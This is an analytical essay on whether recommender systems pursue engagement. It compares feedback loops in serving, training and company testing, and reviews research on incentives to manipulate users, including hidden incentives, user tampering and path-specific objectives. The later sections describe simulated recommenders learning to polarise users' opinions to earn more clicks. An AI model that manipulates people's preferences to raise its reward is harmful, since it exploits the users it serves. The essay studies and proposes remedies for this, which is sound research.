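The essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of optimisation. Selection evaluates many available options and outputs the best one. Control, like the steering of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and cannot undo its steps. When someone opens the app, X scores every remaining candidate before showing any, so its scoring step is selection. It selects for the predicted score, so the predictions limit how well it can choose.

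Once the user reacts, the recommender is also on a single path, because it can't go back and offer a different post. *Selection vs Control* describes chess programs as controllers that contain a search. A recommender has the same structure, but X's ranker predicts only reactions to the post it is scoring, whereas a chess program considers positions many moves ahead.

The ranker's weights are fixed in this loop, but its inputs change. If someone who usually finishes bread videos skips three in a row, the ranker may lower its prediction for the next one, because people in its training data who skipped three usually skipped the fourth. The feed then moves to another topic and recovers some of the lost viewing. This is a fair example of Nagel's plasticity and persistence. The user's interests and the recommendations are also independent in his sense, since the software could show any video to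 a user with any interests.

Sommerhoff's condition is harder to meet, because he required success in every circumstance within a range, and users ignore the great majority of recommended posts. A looser condition, requiring only that the choice of posts make success more likely across different users, would cover recommenders, but it would also cover a newsagent's display of bestselling magazines.

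This loop fails the 1943 criterion. Its software uses the user's reactions to predict what the user will do next, but it doesn't compare 6 minutes of viewing with 10 and detect the shortfall. This matters when a disturbance is unfamiliar. Suppose a redesign makes short videos replay automatically, so that people who have put their phones down appear to watch for several minutes. The fixed ranker will treat those minutes as interest, and nothing in the serving loop would correct the problem even if real viewing collapsed.

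There is even less reason to attribute a goal to a ranker without a user. Flint gives a neural network that identifies faces in images as an example of an AI system that is not an optimising system. A ranker that turns a user's history and a post into fifteen probabilities is the same kind of system.

### The training loop

The error that training corrects is in the ranker's forecasts. If the ranker predicts 10 minutes for A and people watch for 6, training lowers the prediction until the gap closes. The reference value for this prediction error is zero, and the error meets both the 1943 criterion and Powers's test fairly well. When a disturbance changes people's viewing, the error rises and then falls again, but it persists if the logs are no longer sent to the trainer.

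Now suppose everyone becomes bored and watches every video for one minute. The ranker's predictions will be badly wrong at first, but after enough updates it will predict one minute for every video. Training will then have almost nothing left to correct, although engagement has fallen by 90%. Training does nothing to counter the fall because it adjusts the forecasts to match users' behavior and doesn't calculate how to change that behavior.

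Better forecasts usually increase engagement, but only because the scoring weights favour it. The re-estimating ranker, for example, raised engagement from 6 minutes to 8.

The answer is different for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. When watch time is the reward, training adjusts the policy in the direction estimated to increase total reward, so it follows an estimated slope of engagement. The reward determines how far ahead the policy pursues engagement. YouTube's 2019 policy was trained on rewards summed over a few hours, so it could have pursued longer viewing in one evening but not a subscription renewal the next year. Kuaishou's policy pursues getting users to return sooner. It does this by setting the weights for other models' predictions, so it combines a learned goal with ordinary forecasts.

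### The company loop

An A/B test measures a slope almost by definition. To find out whether x should be above or below 5, staff could show one group of users an average of 4.5 strangers' posts in every ten and another group 5.5. By the formula for E, the first group would spend 7.75 minutes on the app and the second 3.75. The difference of −4 minutes for one extra post is the slope at 5. Staff lower x, test again and stop when the difference disappears. Staff measure the slope and act on it, so if the company stopped testing, x would stay where it was.

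The comparison with a control group also removes the effect of outside disturbances. If a heatwave takes 2 minutes off both groups' results, they become 5.75 and 1.75, and the difference is still −4. Statisticians value controlled experiments chiefly for this, but a company that relied on A/B tests alone would not notice a fall in engagement that affected everyone, let alone oppose it. Staff notice such falls by separately monitoring the overall level.

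When staff do defend a level, they usually oppose only decreases. Facebook weakened its model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world" after people opened the app less often. If people had opened it more often, probably no one would have intervened to bring the number back down. Staff compare each new version with the last successful launch, so a gain raises the level they defend.

Ashby's homeostat and the process that Powers thought lay behind learning both make random changes when an essential variable leaves its limits, and stop when it returns. A company that behaved like this would stop testing once it had enough daily users. TikTok's staff kept a change that raised a general measure of engagement by 0.0111%, which looks more like trying to increase engagement than restoring it to a set level. They also launched an earlier version that had no significant overall effect, so engagement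 isn't the only thing they consider.

Taylor's criterion requires a desire and a belief. Staff at these companies meet it, because they want certain metrics to rise and believe that particular changes will raise them. Jonas required a being that has to keep itself alive, and neither a ranker nor a training program does. One could argue that a company has to earn money to continue existing, but Jonas was writing about organisms and probably would not have accepted the comparison.

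The verdicts below are for engagement as the goal. "No" doesn't mean that the loop has no goal of any kind.

| Criterion | Serving loop | Training loop | Company loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of an error (1943) | No | No; it corrects forecasts | When staff defend a level |
| Essential variable kept within limits (Ashby) | No | No | Sometimes, against falls |
| Success in every circumstance (Sommerhoff) | No; most items fail | No, for the same reason | No; some falls go unopposed |
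| Plasticity and persistence (Nagel) | Yes, for familiar disturbances | Yes, together with the scoring rule | Yes, over weeks or months |
| Controlled variable (Powers) | No | No; prediction error passes | Partly; staff oppose falls but not rises |
| Control of the slope, with a separate sensor | No | Only with reinforcement learning | Yes, through A/B tests |
| Desire and belief (Taylor) | No | No | Yes, in the staff |
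| Self-maintenance (Jonas) | No | No | Doubtful |

On the whole, companies pursue engagement, and so do the few recommenders that learn from an engagement reward. An ordinary ranker doesn't, although it is part of a system that selects posts for something close to engagement. The "yes" for the serving loop under Nagel's criterion is probably the weakest verdict in the table, because it depends on which disturbances the training data contained.

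### Accurate forecasts and growing tastes

The loops described so far leave out any effect of recommendations on the user's tastes. If recommendations change those tastes, there is another feedback loop from the recommender through the user and back, and its sign can differ from the forecasting loop's.

Suppose someone receives a baking book, and their interest in bread videos rises by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The ranker's estimate of their interest is now 10 points too low. If the ranker corrects half the error each day, the error falls to 5 points and then 2.5. This negative feedback makes its forecasts more accurate.

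The recommender shows this user more bread videos, which may affect their interest. If each extra point of interest leads to enough extra videos to add another 0.6 of a point, the loop gain is 0.6. An initial rise of 10 points in interest grows to 16, then 19.6, and eventually settles at 25. With a gain of 1.2, the rise goes from 10 to 22 to 36.4, and interest keeps growing until something else limits it. Some people get sick of bread, however, and if each extra point of interest leads to enough videos to remove half a point, the gain is −0.5 and the rise settles at less than 7 points.

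The ranker could forecast the user's interest accurately in all these cases. An auditor who tested the forecasts would find that the ranker regulates prediction error well, while one who tested the user's interest might find a runaway feedback loop in the same software. The two findings would be consistent, but each auditor would have to name the variable tested, as Wimsatt's argument about feedback requires.

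The loop gain also depends on the user, so it isn't a property of the recommender alone. The same ranker with the same weights could have a gain of 0.6 with one user and −0.5 with another. To find the gain, a company would have to measure how people respond, because the scoring code doesn't contain that information.

A positive gain does not show that the recommender is pursuing engagement either. The new enthusiast may watch bread videos instead of gardening videos and spend no more time on the app than before. An audit therefore has to test the sign of the loop through preferences separately from the direction in which the system selects.

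### An audit by disturbance

An auditor outside the company can't easily change the videos on a platform but could change the viewers, by setting up several hundred automated accounts that all follow the same script. Each account watches cooking videos for 10 minutes and football videos for 8, and leaves anything else after a few seconds. The auditor waits until the mix of topics in the feeds settles.

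The auditor then randomly divides the accounts into groups and gives most groups a new script. In one group, for example, the accounts start leaving cooking videos after 6 minutes, and in another they stay for 14. One group keeps the old script as a control, because the available videos and the company's software will both change during the audit. If the feed showed only the topic it favoured, the average viewing time per video would be as follows.

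| Change in the script | Fixed rule | Maximiser | Regulator set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cooking falls to 6 | 6 | 8 | 8, and it tries other topics |
| Cooking rises to 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Football rises to 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Both fall by 3 | 7 | 7 | 7, and it tries other topics |

The fixed-rule column also serves as the prediction in Powers's test, since it gives the result if the feed does nothing about the disturbance.

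Making the favoured topic worse and seeing whether the feed recovers is a poor way to tell a maximiser from a regulator, because both switch to football and get 8 minutes. Two improvements are enough to separate all three systems. When cooking rises to 14, only the regulator cuts back, and when football rises to 12, only the maximiser moves to take advantage of it.

Real feeds mix topics, so the auditor should record how often each one appears. Suppose cooking averages 10 minutes of viewing and football 8, and the feed starts with 70% cooking and 30% football, for an overall average of 9.4 minutes. If football rises to 12 minutes, the overall average rises to 10.6 even if the mix stays the same. If the feed then moves to 30% cooking and 70% football, the average reaches 11.4. The feed's response accounts for only 0.8 minutes of the 2-minute increase, so an auditor who looked only at total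 viewing would overstate it.

Where a platform lets users pause their watch history, the auditor could roughly replicate Powers's step of covering the sensor by pausing that history for half of the accounts before changing the script. If the feed depends on the history, its mix should stop responding in those accounts. A continued response would suggest that the platform uses another record of the same behaviour.

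The auditor also needs a decoy, as with the torpedo, to find out which kind of engagement the feed follows. Some accounts could watch football videos to the end without liking them, and like every cooking video but leave it after a few seconds. The feed would move towards football if it responds mainly to watch time, and towards cooking if it responds mainly to likes. Most feeds use a weighted sum of signals, so the result would probably lie in between. Other accounts could watch both topics for equal times but return to the app sooner after football. A ranker trained only on immediate reactions would be unlikely to favour football, but a policy trained on return visits might.

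These tests mostly concern the serving loop. A few hundred accounts supply a tiny part of the data used to train a large platform's ranker, so a response within hours almost certainly comes from changed inputs to a fixed model. To test the training loop, the auditor would need the company's help to freeze the ranker's weights for a random group of users while updating them for everyone else. If the frozen group then watches less than the others, the updates were supporting engagement, though perhaps only by keeping the forecasts accurate.

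For the company loop, the best evidence is in old test results. An auditor with access could list the tests in which engagement rose but another measure, such as users' ratings of their feeds, got worse, and see which versions the company launched. If the company nearly always chose the version with higher engagement, that would be good evidence of its goal, even if it publicly claimed otherwise. Tests in which every measure improved can't show which one the company was pursuing.

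The design has some weaknesses. A company may detect automated accounts and treat them differently. A feed that rarely shows football won't detect that the accounts have started to like it, so a system that maximises engagement but rarely tries new content may look like one following a fixed rule. Automated accounts also don't develop new tastes from what they are shown. This makes the serving loop easier to study on its own, but it means the audit can't test whether the recommender increases engagement by changing users' preferences.

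### Which loop has the goal?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have described recommenders as agents with goals. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) modelled recommenders as agents whose reward depends on what the user does. Such an agent gains by steering the user towards actions that increase its reward, whether or not those actions are good for the user.

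This description fits a reinforcement learning policy such as Kuaishou's almost exactly. The goal is part of the training loop, and the serving loop uses the policy that training produced. An ordinary ranker has no reward in this sense. Its closest equivalent is the weighted score, which is a prediction about a single item, so an item doesn't score higher for making the user more likely to engage next week.

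One could defend the model as a useful simplification that predicts what a recommender will do however it works inside. For a single recommendation the simplification is harmless, because a reward maximiser and a ranker with the same weights would choose the same post. They would choose differently when a less engaging post now would lead to more engagement later. Whether "steering" is the right word therefore depends a good deal on which kind of system a platform runs.

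Cristianini (2023), in *The Shortcut*, calls recommender systems the first intelligent agents that people deal with every day. He writes that we can regard them as personal assistants or as "control devices" that exist to bring a website more visits, which may not be what the user wants. He stresses that the agent has more power than the user, because it can learn from billions of users and has personal information about each of them.

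Cristianini's description combines all three loops. The software chooses suggestions in the serving loop and learns from billions of people in the training loop. But traffic is mainly measured in the company loop, where staff count visits and decide which version to keep. A ranker that doesn't predict return visits can't aim at traffic by itself. The description is reasonable if the agent includes the staff as well as the software, although the goal of increasing traffic is then largely the staff's. If the agent is only the software, the description fits Kuaishou's policy better than X's ranker.

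A device that only increases traffic does not regulate it, so it does not control traffic in the feedback sense. It might still control users in the everyday sense of having power over them, but that claim is about its effect on people and needs separate evidence.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates systems on eight dimensions of agency instead of asking whether a system such as a recommender is an agent. His example is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose videos that maximise watch time on a platform like YouTube. It scores high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy, and very low on embodiment and on reflection about its own goals.

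Crook defines goal-directedness as behaving in ways that reliably bring about particular states of affairs in varied contexts, which is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. But he justifies the high score by saying that engineers trained the system to maximise a specific objective, which is a fact about its history. Training for an objective makes such behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it when circumstances change, as the example of the replaying videos showed. A disturbance test would be better evidence for the score.

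Crook's verdict of high goal-directedness depends partly on his choice of example. It is plausible for a policy that learns from a reward of watch time, in which case the goal belongs to the training loop. It doesn't automatically extend to a ranker that predicts reactions, and most of the documented feeds still rely on such predictions for their final order. Crook says that the measures used on real platforms are often secret, but he considers it clear that the systems behave as though they were maximising something correlated with time spent. That is probably true of the platforms as a whole, but it leaves open whether the software or the staff do most of the maximising.

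For Crook, autonomy means starting actions without outside prompting. He grants that a recommender chooses videos without supervision, but he marks it down because it does nothing until a user asks for something. That judgement applies to the serving loop, whereas engineers schedule training and staff start tests whenever they like. So the two scores that make his profile distinctive describe different parts of the system, with the goal coming from training and the passivity from serving.

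Crook thinks the combination is risky. People recognise an agent partly by seeing it move or act unprompted, and recognising one puts them on their guard. A feed that only responds to requests doesn't trigger this caution, even if it is very good at keeping people watching when they would rather stop. He admits that the evidence for this last step is only suggestive, since it comes from studies in which researchers varied their descriptions of systems and people's reactions changed.

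Notifications complicate Crook's account. Facebook used a reinforcement learning model to decide whether to send people certain push notifications, so the system could act while the user was doing something else. By Crook's definition, this is more autonomous than choosing the next video, although the task is much narrower. If he is right about how people recognise agents, users who receive such notifications should be more wary of the app than users who don't. A company could test this by turning the notifications off for a random group of users.

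## When changing the user becomes a means to engagement

Stuart Russell thinks a recommender rewarded for clicks would change people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can more easily find things that a predictable person will click on. In the passage of *Human Compatible* that Freitas-Groff quotes, he adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

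The gain doesn't require anyone to become more interested in politics. Suppose someone clicks on half of the left-wing articles they see and half of the right-wing ones. A recommender gets 50 clicks per hundred articles whichever kind it shows. If the same person comes to click on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, their average interest is still 50%, but a recommender that has learned which kind they like gets 90 clicks. (A user who predictably clicked on nothing would be worthless to it, so "predictable" is a slightly misleading word for what pays.)

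Russell's book makes the claim about content-selection algorithms in general. At a 2019 seminar he made it specifically about reinforcement learning, which he said changes the state of the world to maximise its reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes his next remark, "The state of the world in this case is your brain". The claim about reinforcement learning is easier to defend than the general one, since most documented feeds don't choose their posts by reinforcement learning.

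Freitas-Groff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change users to increase engagement, but doubted that this was happening in 2021. Changing people is hard, so any gain would probably be indistinguishable from noise or small compared with the gain from matching their existing tastes. To settle the matter, we have to ask separately whether changing users would increase engagement and whether a particular system could learn to do it.

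### Paths from posts to clicks

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to study what a system has an incentive to do. In these diagrams, nodes are joined by arrows. A decision node represents a choice the system makes, a utility node represents something it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow means that one thing affects another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so feedback has to be drawn as a sequence of steps over time, with separate nodes for a user's opinions before and after the system's choice.

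Their diagram of a recommender has one decision, which is what posts to show. The user's original opinions come before it, along with a model of those opinions that informs the choice. Clicks are the utility. Posts affect clicks directly, because some posts are more tempting than others, but there is also a longer path:

posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by comparing two expected utilities. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

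E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

given what the system knows when it chooses. On the left, X alone behaves as though the system had chosen d, and everything else follows from the actual decision.

Suppose a recommender can show someone a hundred calm posts or a hundred angry ones. The calm posts would leave the person's opinions unchanged and get 25 clicks. The angry posts would get 30, because reading them makes the person angrier and more likely to click. The angry posts are therefore the best choice for maximizing clicks. If the person's opinions stayed as the calm posts would have left them, the angry posts would get only 20 clicks, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the person's opinions.

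We can rule out an incentive without such numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if the variable lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node. Influenced opinions lie on such a path, but original opinions don't, because no post can change what someone thought before reading it. This holds even though a recommender might gain if people had always held stronger views. Carey and colleagues similarly note that a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it couldn't cause it.

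If the diagram is right, the theorem can rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. There is no incentive without a path, but a path shows only that some numbers would create an incentive, and the real ones may not. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, so it can't answer Freitas-Groff's objection that the gain may be tiny.

An incentive may also make no difference to what the system does. Suppose the calm posts got 15 clicks instead of 25. The angry posts would still get 30 clicks with their effect on opinions and 20 without it, so the incentive remains. But the recommender would now choose the angry posts even if they didn't change anyone's opinions, because 20 is more than 15.

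### Hidden and revealed incentives

Training doesn't always find behaviour that would improve performance, so Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an incentive from its effect on a learner. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data, such as in who uses a site or what they like. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

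For example, a model could score better on a test by memorising the answers. Engineers keep the test data out of its training, so the incentive exists but is hidden. A learner may also fail to pursue an incentive that is revealed to it, perhaps because the effect of each post on people is too hard to learn, or because it gains more from other improvements. Freitas-Groff's doubts about the systems of 2021 were mostly of this last kind.

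Training that counts only immediate reward can hide an incentive to increase later reward. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points a round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. But if the discount factor is zero, training counts only the current round, in which defecting is always half a point better. A recommender is in the same position if showing users an article that gets few clicks today would make them keener to read tomorrow.

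Now suppose an outer process regularly compares many such learners, using only their scores in the latest round, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has been cooperating scores 0, because it collects the benefit of its own previous move, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5. The cooperators spread, as often happened in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, even though each learner's own training still ignores the future.

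In the training loop of an ordinary ranker, the incentive to change users is probably hidden. Each update compares a forecast with a logged reaction and gives a post no credit for what the user does a week later. Reinforcement learning can reveal the incentive, but only over the period that the reward covers. The reward for YouTube's 2019 policy covered a few hours, which left little time for a change in taste to increase it. Kuaishou's policy has more opportunity to benefit from such a change because its reward depends on how soon people come back. Setting the discount factor to zero isn't a complete safeguard, since Krueger and colleagues found that one standard algorithm sometimes kept cooperating without an outer process.

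The company loop is also an outer process, so it can favour a version that happened to change people's tastes. Measuring clicks over a short period doesn't prevent this. If staff run a test for two months but compare only the last day's clicks, each version has still had two months to affect its own group of users, and it can benefit from those effects just as the cooperators did. The risk therefore also depends on how long each version keeps the same users before staff compare the results.

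The outer process in the experiments copied whole models many times during training, whereas staff choose among a handful of versions. The effect of changed tastes also has to stand out from the effects of the versions' other differences. But a large platform can detect very small changes in engagement, so long A/B tests probably reveal the incentive to the company loop. How often companies end up pursuing it, knowingly or not, is an empirical question.

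Krueger and colleagues proposed hiding the incentive again by context swapping. They rotate the learners through several copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner to arrive. A company could do something similar by reassigning users to different versions every day. Context swapping worked well in the simple games but not in a simulated recommender. Reassigning users daily would also stop staff from noticing slow harm, such as the effect of Facebook's extra notifications.

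### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a reinforcement learning recommender that manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. In their opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram of the problem therefore needs a node for interests that the records don't capture, and recommendations can affect later rewards through that node.

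Under their first definition, user tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect these interests, meaning that it can affect them and that doing so would raise its expected reward. Both versions of the angry-posts example meet this condition, since the change in opinions raises clicks from 20 to 30.

Their second definition says that a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In that world, the angry posts get 20 clicks. If the calm posts get 25, training would produce a recommender that shows calm posts there but angry posts in the real world, so the system exploits user tampering. If the calm posts get 15, training leads to angry posts in both worlds, so the system doesn't exploit user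 tampering.

Whether a system manipulates preferences depends on why it selected its recommendations, so the second definition is the right test. It requires that the opportunity to manipulate users changed what the system does, while the first requires only that manipulation would increase engagement. The second definition can be applied without finding an intention in the ranker's weights.

The test should be refined to leave past changes in taste in place and remove only the effect of the next recommendation on future tastes. Suppose that watching three bread videos gives people a taste for them, so that 60% click on a fourth, compared with 50% in a world where videos don't affect tastes. A gardening video gets 55% in both worlds. A ranker that predicts only the next click would show bread in the first world and gardening in the second, which would count as exploitation under Kasirzadeh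 and Evans's wording. But the ranker is only responding to a taste that already exists.

Even with this refinement, the comparison is very hard to run on a live platform because it requires a second policy trained on people whose tastes recommendations can't affect, and no such people exist. The company could train that policy in a simulation, but the result would then depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people change. Training is also partly random, so two policies trained on the same users will disagree somewhere, and one disagreement is enough to meet the definition. An auditor would have to train each policy several times and look for differences larger than those between repeated runs.

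Comparing a far-sighted policy with a short-sighted one is easier but less informative, because the two can differ for harmless reasons. A far-sighted recommender might show an unfamiliar topic to find out whether the user likes it. Freitas-Groff gives the example of a recommender that introduces someone to a YouTube channel because they will probably want to watch the next few videos too. This makes the person aware of the channel without changing what they want.

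### Removing the incentive

A recommender has an incentive to change opinions only if two links hold: posts influence opinions, and opinions influence the reward. Carey and colleagues think designers can't do much about the first link but can cut the second by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original opinions to make the predictions. In the example, this model would predict 20 clicks for the angry posts and 25 for the calm ones, so the recommender would choose the calm posts. It would still have a reason to show people things they like.

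This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If the company trained it on people who had already read a long run of angry posts, it might predict 30 clicks for the next hundred, and the system would again have an incentive to change the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Carey and colleagues warn that if some other variable in the reward rises and falls with users' opinions, a system could learn the same behaviour by pursuing that proxy.

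Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people change for their own reasons. If someone takes up politics after an election, a recommender that relies on last year's model will keep showing them little of it. The company could update the model every month, but the new data would include the effects of last month's recommendations. A system that maximised reward over a year could then gain by changing users this month and collecting the reward after the update. To avoid this, the company would need to separate the changes recommendations caused from those that would have happened anyway, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

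Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it ought to be in. Political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective scores each action by

U(action, with the delicate part as it would be under a default action)

so a recommender gets credit for earning a user's loyalty with good service, but not for clicks that it gains by changing their beliefs. Designers can estimate the delicate part by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how it normally changes, or by keeping it fixed. The frozen model of original opinions is an example of the last approach.

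Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a machine trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 point. A shortcut beside a river is worth 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person into the river. Under a path-specific objective, the machine gets no credit for a shortcut it opened by pushing someone, so it goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the shortcut. A recommender with this kind of objective could show more politics to someone who had become interested on their own, which partly meets the objection about outdated models. It would also respond to an interest that its own earlier posts had created by accident, because each new decision starts from the person's tastes at that moment.

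One weakness is that experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects beyond a single step. Suppose an article brings someone back to the app the next day, and what they read then changes their politics. The designers allow the first effect but not the second. To calculate the score, we have to count the person's clicks as if they returned, but work out their politics as if they hadn't. We can do this in a simulation but not with a real user, so the designers have to rely on assumptions about how people change.

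A more basic weakness is that a recommender can change users' tastes without having an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Tastes weren't stable in their own simulation, where even random recommendations caused some drift. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also consider that the content someone finds most interesting might be the content that would radicalise them. In that case, a path-specific objective would give the recommender no reason to avoid that content.

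A company could instead keep its recommender short-sighted, but this can greatly reduce the number of successful recommendations. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which users leave after the first recommendation they dislike. Every user likes about 80% of the items in one category. In the other category, half of the users like 95% of items and the rest like 10%, for an average of 52.5%. A short-sighted recommender always chooses the first category and gets about 4 successful recommendations per user. Always choosing the second gets about 9.6, because the users who like it stay for a long time. The paper proves that the short-sighted policy can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. Nobody's tastes change in this example, so the benefit the company would give up doesn't come from manipulating users.

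Users may be able to weaken the first link themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their preferences from drifting. The paper cites surveys in which users report choosing content strategically, and a psychological theory that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. If so, users could recover by following fewer recommendations. This doesn't require the company's cooperation, but people must notice the drift and object to it, and someone whose preferences have already changed may no longer want to go back.

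Russell wants to replace fixed objectives with machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. But in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) admits that such a machine might still gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He also asks whether it should serve the person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035. Anyone who keeps a fixed model of a user's original opinions has chosen to serve the earlier person, and the later one might not agree with that choice.

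The company loop can also undo a remedy that works in training. Even if engineers train every recommender with a path-specific objective, staff may launch the one whose effect on tastes brings people back most often. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by applying the correction to the outer process, so the score used to choose which recommenders to copy left out the effect of changed preferences. To do the same with A/B tests, a company would have to estimate how often people would have come back if their tastes hadn't changed, then launch the version that did best on that estimate, even if another version got more visits.

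## Simulated recommenders that shift preferences

In a simulation, a line or two of code sets how each recommendation changes a user's tastes. Researchers can delete that code to create users whose tastes never respond to recommendations, which no live platform has. They can also run the same users again with another algorithm, and look up what each user likes instead of guessing from clicks.

The researchers also decide how easily the simulated users' preferences change, so preference drift in a simulation isn't evidence about real people. But they don't program the recommender to use its influence in a particular way, so a simulation can show whether a particular learning algorithm learns to use it.

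### Better forecasts from a changed audience

Krueger and colleagues began with two "unit tests", problems so small that a learner will almost certainly exploit an incentive if training reveals one. One was the game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. In the other, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the most accurate forecast is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be 0.

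Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts 0 and 0 has an average loss of 2 per round. One that forecasts 0 and slightly over 0.5 lowers its average loss to about 1.25 by making the numbers easier to predict. It has no loss on the first number, and its loss on the second rises from 1 to about 1.25.

Ordinary training almost never led to this, because each update reduced only the current round's loss. When the researchers added population-based training, the outer process that replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest, the forecasts often rose above 0.5, even though the loss was defined the same way. This happened more often with large populations, which are more likely to include a learner that forecasts high by chance, and with frequent comparisons, which give such a learner more opportunities to be copied.

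There is weaker evidence that this can happen without an outer process. In the game, the Q-learning algorithm mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers gave it an artificial memory of a round in which defecting went badly. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Two effects are built in:

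loyalty of that type of user → loyalty + 0.03 × their interest in the top article

interest in the top article's topic → interest + 0.003

The program then rescaled the interests, so a gain in one topic reduced the others. Loyal types visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the audience, once with population-based training and once without. Every ten steps, the population-based version copied the learners with the most accurate predictions.

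Some drift was inevitable, since showing any article raises interest in its topic. Population-based training made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and it also increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. This is close to Russell's prediction that a recommender would make its users more predictable, but much of the change came from different users visiting the site rather than from users changing their minds.

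Population-based training also made the forecasts improve faster, so the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below that level. They concluded that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. That may be right, but high accuracy could also be a result of the shift, because an audience of one type is easier to predict. There is no reason to expect the same threshold on a real platform.

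Context swapping, which rotates learners between copies, mostly worked in the unit tests, but with ten learners and very frequent comparisons, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. On the news site, it did not significantly change the drift under population-based training. The researchers think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the audience diverge, so a learner that moves to another copy meets users with different interests.

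### Polarising users to earn more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans considered these learners too different from the reinforcement learning recommenders that researchers were developing by then. Their own 2023 simulation was an early demonstration that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would polarise users if doing so earned more clicks.

In each episode the recommender shows one user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets one point per click. Its only inputs are the numbers of articles shown and clicked so far from each source. There are five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The centrist starts at 40% for centrist articles and 20% for each of the others. There is also a "moderate left" user, and two right-wing users mirror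 the two on the left.

The simulation is designed so that opposing articles polarise people. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change.

This example assumes the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles yields an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first yields only 0.7 expected clicks from those seven, but it raises the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to the 75% maximum. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, then yield 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. In an episode of only five articles, starting with right-wing articles would reduce the expected clicks. One right-wing article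 followed by four left-wing ones would yield 0.1 + 4 × 0.44 = 1.86 clicks, compared with 2 for five left-wing articles.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Companies would use a version with a neural network, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simple version because it provably converges to the best policy. They then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user.

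With left-wing users, the policy mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the episode, and the clicks revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The pattern also appeared with users not seen in training, including an "extreme left" one. The policy mostly showed the centrist user articles that matched their original preferences.

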